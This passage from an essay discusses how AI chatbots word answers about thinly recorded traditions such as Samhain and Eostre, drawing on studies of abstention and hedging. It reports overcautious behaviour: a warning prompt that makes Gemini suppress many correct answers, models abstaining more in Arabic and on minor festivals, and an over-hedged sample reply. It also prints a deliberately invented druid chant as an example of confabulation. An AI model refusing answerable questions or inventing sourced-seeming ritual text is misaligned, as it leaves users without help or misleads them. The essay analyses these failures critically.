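With the warning, Gemini had an error rate of 1% in Arabic, but it answered only 9% of the questions correctly. Without the warning, on the full set, it had answered 26% fully correctly and another 51% partly correctly. The warning therefore seems to have suppressed many good answers along with the bad ones.

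Language also affected abstention more than knowledge did. Without the warning, Gemini answered 41% of questions fully correctly in English and 26% in Arabic, a gap too small to justify abstaining more than four times as often in Arabic. Each model answered only 48 questions per language, and all the models are now old. Still, the results show that a prompt can change how often a model abstains without making it much better at choosing when to do so.

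Some of the models that Bhatia and colleagues tested without retrieval also attempted very few questions. The last two columns below show their English results in points per hundred questions, after applying the penalties from the threshold rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 47.9% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 17.7 | −42.7 |
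| ALLaM-7B | 32.8% | 63.7% | 3.5% | −30.9 | −158.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.0% | 4.2% | 81.8% | 9.8 | 1.4 |

With a penalty of 1, Fanar comes first because it gives far more right answers. With a penalty of 3, Qwen comes first, although it leaves four out of five questions unanswered. The better model depends on how much harm a false answer does. "Not attempted" covers any reply that neither gives the correct answer nor contradicts it, so some of Qwen's replies in this category may have been vague or unfinished rather than cautious.

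This drawback may mostly affect followers of small traditions. A cautious model will probably still answer questions about Easter, which appears thousands of times in its training data. It is more likely to abstain on a minor festival, even if a good ethnography describes it. Someone who gets no answer may then try a less cautious chatbot that invents one.

### Teaching attested, reconstructed and unattested as separate labels

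"I don't know" can also be the wrong reply when evidence is plentiful. One question from Atif and colleagues concerns the ruling on funeral prayers for someone whose body is absent. Muhammad once offered such a prayer for Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat this as a privilege of the Prophet and do not prescribe the prayer for others, whereas the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do. A model with this information should report both positions, because abstaining would hide a well-documented disagreement.

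Abstention training teaches a model to decline when it lacks the information to answer, whereas a historian's labels, such as "attested" and "unattested", describe the evidence for a claim. A model may lack information about an attested custom, or it may have reliable information that a chant is unattested. Training a model to use these labels would require examples that each contain a claim, its label and the evidence for that label.

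| Claim | Label | Evidence to include |
|---|---|---|
| The pagan English held feasts for Eostre in April | Attested | The passage from Bede, with a note that he is the only source and names no informant |
| The pagan Germans worshipped a goddess called Ostara | Reconstructed | The German word for Easter and Grimm's argument from it |
| Eostre's worshippers sang a particular hymn | Unattested | A list of the sources that scholars have searched |

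The unattested examples are the hardest to write, because no single passage can show that no evidence survives. Their labels would also need dates, since new evidence can turn up. For example, a claim about the mother goddesses called Austriahenae would have been unattested until archaeologists found their inscriptions in 1958.

The examples should also include obscure claims with good sources and popular claims without any, so that a model can't get the labels right by judging familiarity. Researchers should then test the model on traditions that weren't in its training examples, to check that it can apply the labels to new evidence and hasn't just memorised the answers about Eostre.

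Several existing resources contain part of what is needed:

- Collections of inscriptions mark restored letters with square brackets, which separates attested text from reconstruction letter by letter.
- Hadith collections often come with grades of authenticity.
- The IslamicEval annotations show which false quotations have no real text behind them.
- The questions from Atif and colleagues record whether the four schools agree, as well as what each one holds.

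None of these classifies claims about customs and rites as attested, reconstructed or unattested. The closest proposal is in *Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026), a survey of the field. It calls for systems that distinguish what a text states from what jurists infer from it, check how authentic a hadith is, and show where schools disagree. Islam has long-established methods for all three. For folk customs, a team would first have to collect the sources and agree on how to judge them.

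Annotators wouldn't always agree, for instance about whether the Māori god Io predates Christian influence. If they voted and the data kept only the winning label, a model would learn to state one side's view as fact. The training example should instead record both views, who holds them and what evidence each side relies on.

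## Wording an answer about a thinly recorded tradition

When a model has learned not to invent an answer, its response still has to explain why it can't give one. "I'm not sure" can mean that the model lacks the information, that no source survives, that scholars disagree or that communities differ. The user needs to know which reason applies because a search may help if the model is missing a fact, but it won't help if a prayer was never written down.

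### Four meanings of "I'm not sure"

Samhain, the Gaelic festival at the start of winter, supplies an example of each. It falls on 1 November and begins the evening before.

| Meaning | Question | Suitable wording | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | How did one village in Mayo keep Samhain in the 1930s? | "I don't know. Irish schoolchildren wrote down local customs in 1937–39, and the Schools' Collection may cover that village." | A search |
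| No source survives | What words did druids speak at Samhain? | "No known source records the words." | A new discovery |
| Scholars disagree | Was Samonios, a month on an ancient calendar from Gaul, the month of Samhain? | "Some scholars equate them because the names are alike. Others put Samonios in summer, because its name seems to contain the word for summer." | Better evidence |
| Communities differ | When should modern Druids celebrate? | "Many groups choose 31 October. Groups in the southern hemisphere often celebrate around 1 May, when their winter is coming." | Each group's own decision |

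Scholars disagree about where Samonios fell in the Gaulish year, and at least one group is wrong because it had only one place. But Druids in Ireland and Australia can celebrate the same festival six months apart without either group being mistaken.

Models have difficulty determining which meaning applies. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method for finding out whether a model is uncertain because a question is unclear or because the model lacks knowledge. The researchers had a model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. After they clarified the questions and repeated the test, the uncertainty of Llama3-8B, a small model, fell by 37% on those the method had classed as ambiguous.

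Comparing a model's answers can't show whether a fact is lost or only missing from the model's memory, since the model would guess in both cases. To say that no known source records something, a model needs a specialist's statement to that effect or a thorough search. Otherwise it should make the weaker claim "I don't know of a source".

### A request for the druids' words

Suppose a user is planning a ceremony for 31 October and asks a chatbot for the words druids spoke at Samhain. A confabulated reply might read:

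> On the eve of Samhain, druids from all over Ireland gathered on the Hill of Tlachtga. The chief druid lit the sacred fire and spoke the Calling of the Gate: "Door of the west, stand open. Mothers of our mothers, come in from the dark." Your group can repeat it three times, as the druids did.

Tlachtga is a real hill in County Meath. Geoffrey Keating, an Irish priest and historian, wrote in the 1630s that druids used to meet there on the eve of Samhain and burn sacrifices. The "Calling of the Gate", its words and the three repetitions are invented. A user who looks up Tlachtga will find references to the druids and the fire, and may assume the words come from the same source.

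An over-hedged reply avoids this mistake but doesn't help:

> I can't be certain about this. Information on the druids is limited, accounts vary, and scholars may disagree. Practices also differ between communities, so you may want to consult an expert before planning a ceremony.

Each sentence is defensible, but together they don't distinguish between the four meanings. The user can't tell whether the words are lost or whether an expert could supply them, and still has nothing to read at the ceremony.

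A good reply could be:

> No known source records the words druids spoke at Samhain. Medieval Irish texts describe it as a time of feasts and assemblies. In the 1630s, more than a thousand years after Ireland began to turn Christian, the historian Geoffrey Keating wrote that druids once burned sacrifices on the Hill of Tlachtga that night, but he doesn't quote any prayers. An Irish glossary from about 900 mentions druids chanting over fires at Beltane, the May festival. They may have done the same at Samhain, but that is an inference. The words in today's Druid ceremonies are modern. Many groups use a prayer by Iolo Morganwg, who died in 1826, and I can give you that. Or you could use this, which I've just written:
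>
> **A New Verse for Samhain**
>
> We do not have the old words, so these are ours.
> The fields are bare, and the dark comes early.
> We light this fire for the people we miss
> and keep a place for them beside it.

The first sentence answers the question without opening with "I'm not sure", because the model can be quite sure that the words are missing from the record. The historical claims include dates, so the user can see how long after the events Keating wrote. Only the claim about chanting at Samhain has a "may", and it comes right after the evidence for it, so the user can judge how good a guide Beltane is to Samhain.

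"Modern" gives the age of today's ceremonies without belittling them. The reply leaves out Iolo Morganwg's forgeries because his date alone shows that the prayer isn't ancient. It also offers a four-line verse at once, because a reader who doesn't want it can easily ignore it.

If the user had asked for the words a particular Druid order says at Samhain, the question would be about that order's practice. The model should then give the order's own text, if it has that text, and could leave out the history unless the user asked for it.

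### How readers interpret hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond to expressions of uncertainty in a chatbot's answers. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one of these groups, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike.

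| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. The effects of impersonal doubt were smaller and could have been due to chance. But this is weak evidence that "I" works better, because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a bigger drop than in the first-person group.

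The participants' explanations for the doubt are more useful for wording an answer about a lost prayer. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed poor or conflicting information, or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). So an answer can use "I don't know" for a gap in the model's knowledge and "no known source" for a gap in the record. The differences are modest, though, and many readers will miss the distinction unless the answer explains it.

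The usual words for marking an inference may also convey too little doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% when it began either "It's most likely" or "I am sure it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But if readers take "most likely" to mean "certainly", a historian who uses it for a reconstruction also needs to give the evidence.

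Giving the evidence carries a risk because it makes an answer longer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A page of history about Tlachtga could make an invented chant more believable, which is a good reason to say first that the words are missing and to keep the history short.

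Hedges help most when they are attached to the doubtful claims. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see what it chooses. With the AI's usual vague messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the AI described each piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, they accepted only 36% of those and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

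The researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where the hedges went, the hedges could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was barely better than chance at picking out mistakes. (Poelitz and colleagues also write that hedging did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. In fact, first-person hedges raised it by about nine percentage points.)

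Readers don't agree on what a confidence percentage means, even though it might seem more precise than words. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took this as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the certainty values came from.

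Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medication. Among those who saw a confidence rating, people rated answers marked "high confidence" 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked "low confidence" 3.62. Their ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Both effects were small, but the confidence rating influenced people as much as the answer's correctness did, so a wrong rating could easily cancel out their own judgement.

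Readers seem to prefer an explanation of where the doubt comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents a system that checks a claim against several passages and points out where they conflict. People judged its explanations more helpful and informative than the alternatives. This supports telling the user why scholars disagree about Samonios instead of just saying the matter is uncertain.

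Admitting that experts disagree may slightly reduce an answer's credibility. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that communicating gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while communicating disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are too small to justify hiding a real dispute, but they support treating the kinds of uncertainty separately, as Gustafson and Rice (2020) did with 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*.

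These studies mostly covered medicine, science and everyday facts. People may respond differently to doubts about a ritual they love.

### Academic standards and religious belief

A practitioner could object that saying "no known source" makes the historian the judge of a tradition whose practitioners never asked for one. A woman who learned a prayer from her grandmother doesn't need a document to know that it is hers, and a Druid may believe that the right words come through inspiration at the fire.

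But the phrase describes only the historical record. A Druid who receives words through inspiration can agree that no ancient text contains them. A model can also give the tradition's account alongside the historian's, attributing each clearly, or leave the history out when nobody has asked for it. For example, someone who asks which prayer their church says at a graveside needs to know the prayer but probably doesn't need to know its date.

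Models seem to leave religion out by default, at least in answers to personal questions. The main evidence is the AllFaith Benchmark, released in May 2026 by CEFE-AI, a consortium of Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to 27 models about matters such as forgiveness, addiction and whether friends may lie to each other. None of the questions mentioned religion. An answer got full marks if it referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, 8.4% of answers did.

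The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect the answer to each question to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that for grief and loss, people expected religion 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. For ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%.

This gap is large partly because the researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. People's average rating was only about "maybe", and people may expect religion in an answer without wanting it there. The marking may also have been too strict. One published example counts as having no religious content, although GPT-5.4 had suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

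Wingate and colleagues are also inconsistent about grief. Their abstract lists it among the practical subjects on which models seldom mention religion, but in their results it is one of the subjects on which models mention religion most.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether models describe religions accurately. But if a model leaves prayer out of its advice on grief and brings up religion mainly to point out that a rite is unattested, believers will have good reason to think it is applying someone else's standards.

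### Oral and Indigenous traditions

Even if a model labels every tradition by the same rule, the labels won't affect them all equally. Churches and courts employed clerks, so their traditions left records, while many Indigenous peoples passed theirs on by word of mouth. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) on AI companies' search for moral principles, argues that treating religion as a "rule book" suits scriptural religions, mostly the Abrahamic ones, and risks distorting others. Asking for written evidence could similarly distort oral traditions.

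Documented oral accounts count as attestation, which removes part of the problem. The model also has to be as strict with written traditions as with oral ones. If it points out that an Aboriginal story reached print long after the events it describes, then in an answer about the Gospels it should point out that most scholars date the earliest one to about forty years after Jesus died.

Another AllFaith study suggests a way to check this. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell 20 models that they had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. The study covered 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, in every combination and in both directions. Another model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). The researchers then calculated:

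asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

Here R is the number of religions, Jᵣ is the average score for joining religion r and Lᵣ is the average score for leaving it. If a model scored 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, that religion would add 2 to the total before averaging.

All 20 models treated religions asymmetrically. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because religions differ in ways that might justify different advice, such as whether they accept converts.

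Researchers could test labels in the same way by writing pairs of questions about claims from different traditions that have equally good evidence. For example, one question might be about an Indigenous tradition and the other about a Christian one, with each claim resting on a single text written several centuries after the event. If a model adds a caveat only to its answer about the Indigenous tradition, it is applying a double standard.

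An answer can also explain why the record is thin. If there is evidence of a ban, "Missionaries banned the ceremony before anyone described it" is fairer than "unattested", which can suggest that the ceremony never existed.

Sometimes the knowledge exists but the community has chosen not to share it. In 1976, Pitjantjatjara people won a court order in Australia's Northern Territory against a book in which the anthropologist Charles Mountford revealed secret religious knowledge that men had shared with him in confidence decades earlier. If someone asks about a restricted ceremony, the model should explain that the community restricts knowledge of it, and shouldn't repeat leaked details or invent a substitute.

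Even with better wording, the burden remains unequal because answers about oral traditions will still contain more gaps. A gap can harm a people who have to prove continuity in court, as the Yorta Yorta had to. Wording can't supply missing records, though communities can document more of their traditions on their own terms.

### Caveats that make answers useless

Users have some reason to resent being told that no answer exists. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a chatbot's replies to 18 questions. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

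Giving a short reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Among participants who received two refusals, adding a reason such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. Among those who received four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to be candid about the druids, because the record lacks answers to nearly every question about their prayers.

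User satisfaction is a poor guide to what a model should do here, because users would be more satisfied with the invented chant. Still, the caveats have to be few and the answers useful, or users will turn to less careful chatbots. The model can explain once, rather than in every reply, that the druids left no writings. It doesn't need a caveat for the first verse of Genesis, or for any claim whose status wouldn't matter to the user. Unlike the refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested, the Samhain reply gives the user something to read at the ceremony.

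In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, expressing doubt in the first person lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but expressing it impersonally did not. "No known source records the words" may therefore put users off less than "I'm not sure".

### Labels that users leave out

The user may copy the Samhain verse without the explanation, as the bride did with her Celtic blessing. But the verse's title and first line both show that it is new, so someone would have to remove them deliberately to hide that.

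Factual claims can carry their labels in a similar way. A "perhaps" is as easy to drop as Oberle's "seems" was, but the source in "Keating wrote in the 1630s that druids met at Tlachtga" is harder to remove because it is the subject of the sentence. A user who badly wants an ancient chant can still remove any label. The experiments on hedging tested people's reactions just after they read an answer, so they don't show how well either wording survives copying.

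### Who decides what is contested

Someone has to decide which questions a model treats as open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, according to ABC News. An average doesn't work for many religious questions. For example, the Sunni schools disagree about funeral prayers for an absent body, and a position halfway between theirs wouldn't help a mourner.

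AI companies consult religious people. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Consultation is useful, but the company chooses whom to invite, and different questions need different authorities.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| What does a text contain? | Anyone who can check a reliable edition |
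| How old is a practice? | Historians inside or outside the community, from the evidence |
| What does it mean, and who may perform it? | The community |
| Is it sacred or divinely inspired? | Believers, who may disagree with one another |

Even within one religion, the choice of authority can affect which answers count as correct. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes an earlier test, IslamTrust, that scores models against principles that Sunnis agree on. The best model matched those principles 66.5% of the time. The test is reasonable for an app that serves Sunnis, but a model that accurately explained a Shia position could lose marks.

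When authorities qualified to answer a question disagree and the user's decision depends on the answer, a model should report several of their views. It should name the authorities, because "some say" doesn't help a Hanafi Muslim find the Hanafi view. If the user has mentioned their own tradition, the model should give that tradition's answer first.

When the evidence is strong, it is better for a model to give a single verdict. For example, it shouldn't present an ancient origin for the Gorsedd as an equally good theory just because some people prefer it. It can still report that people once believed it.

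Any such judgement may need revising. In 1996 two students found a skeleton about 8,500 years old near Kennewick, Washington State. Local tribes claimed the man as an ancestor and asked to rebury him. Several scientists disputed the connection, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. A DNA study in 2015 found that he was more closely related to living Native Americans than to any other people, and the tribes buried him in 2017. An answer from 2005 that reported both claims and the evidence for each would only have needed updating after the study, but treating the court's ruling as final would have made it badly wrong.
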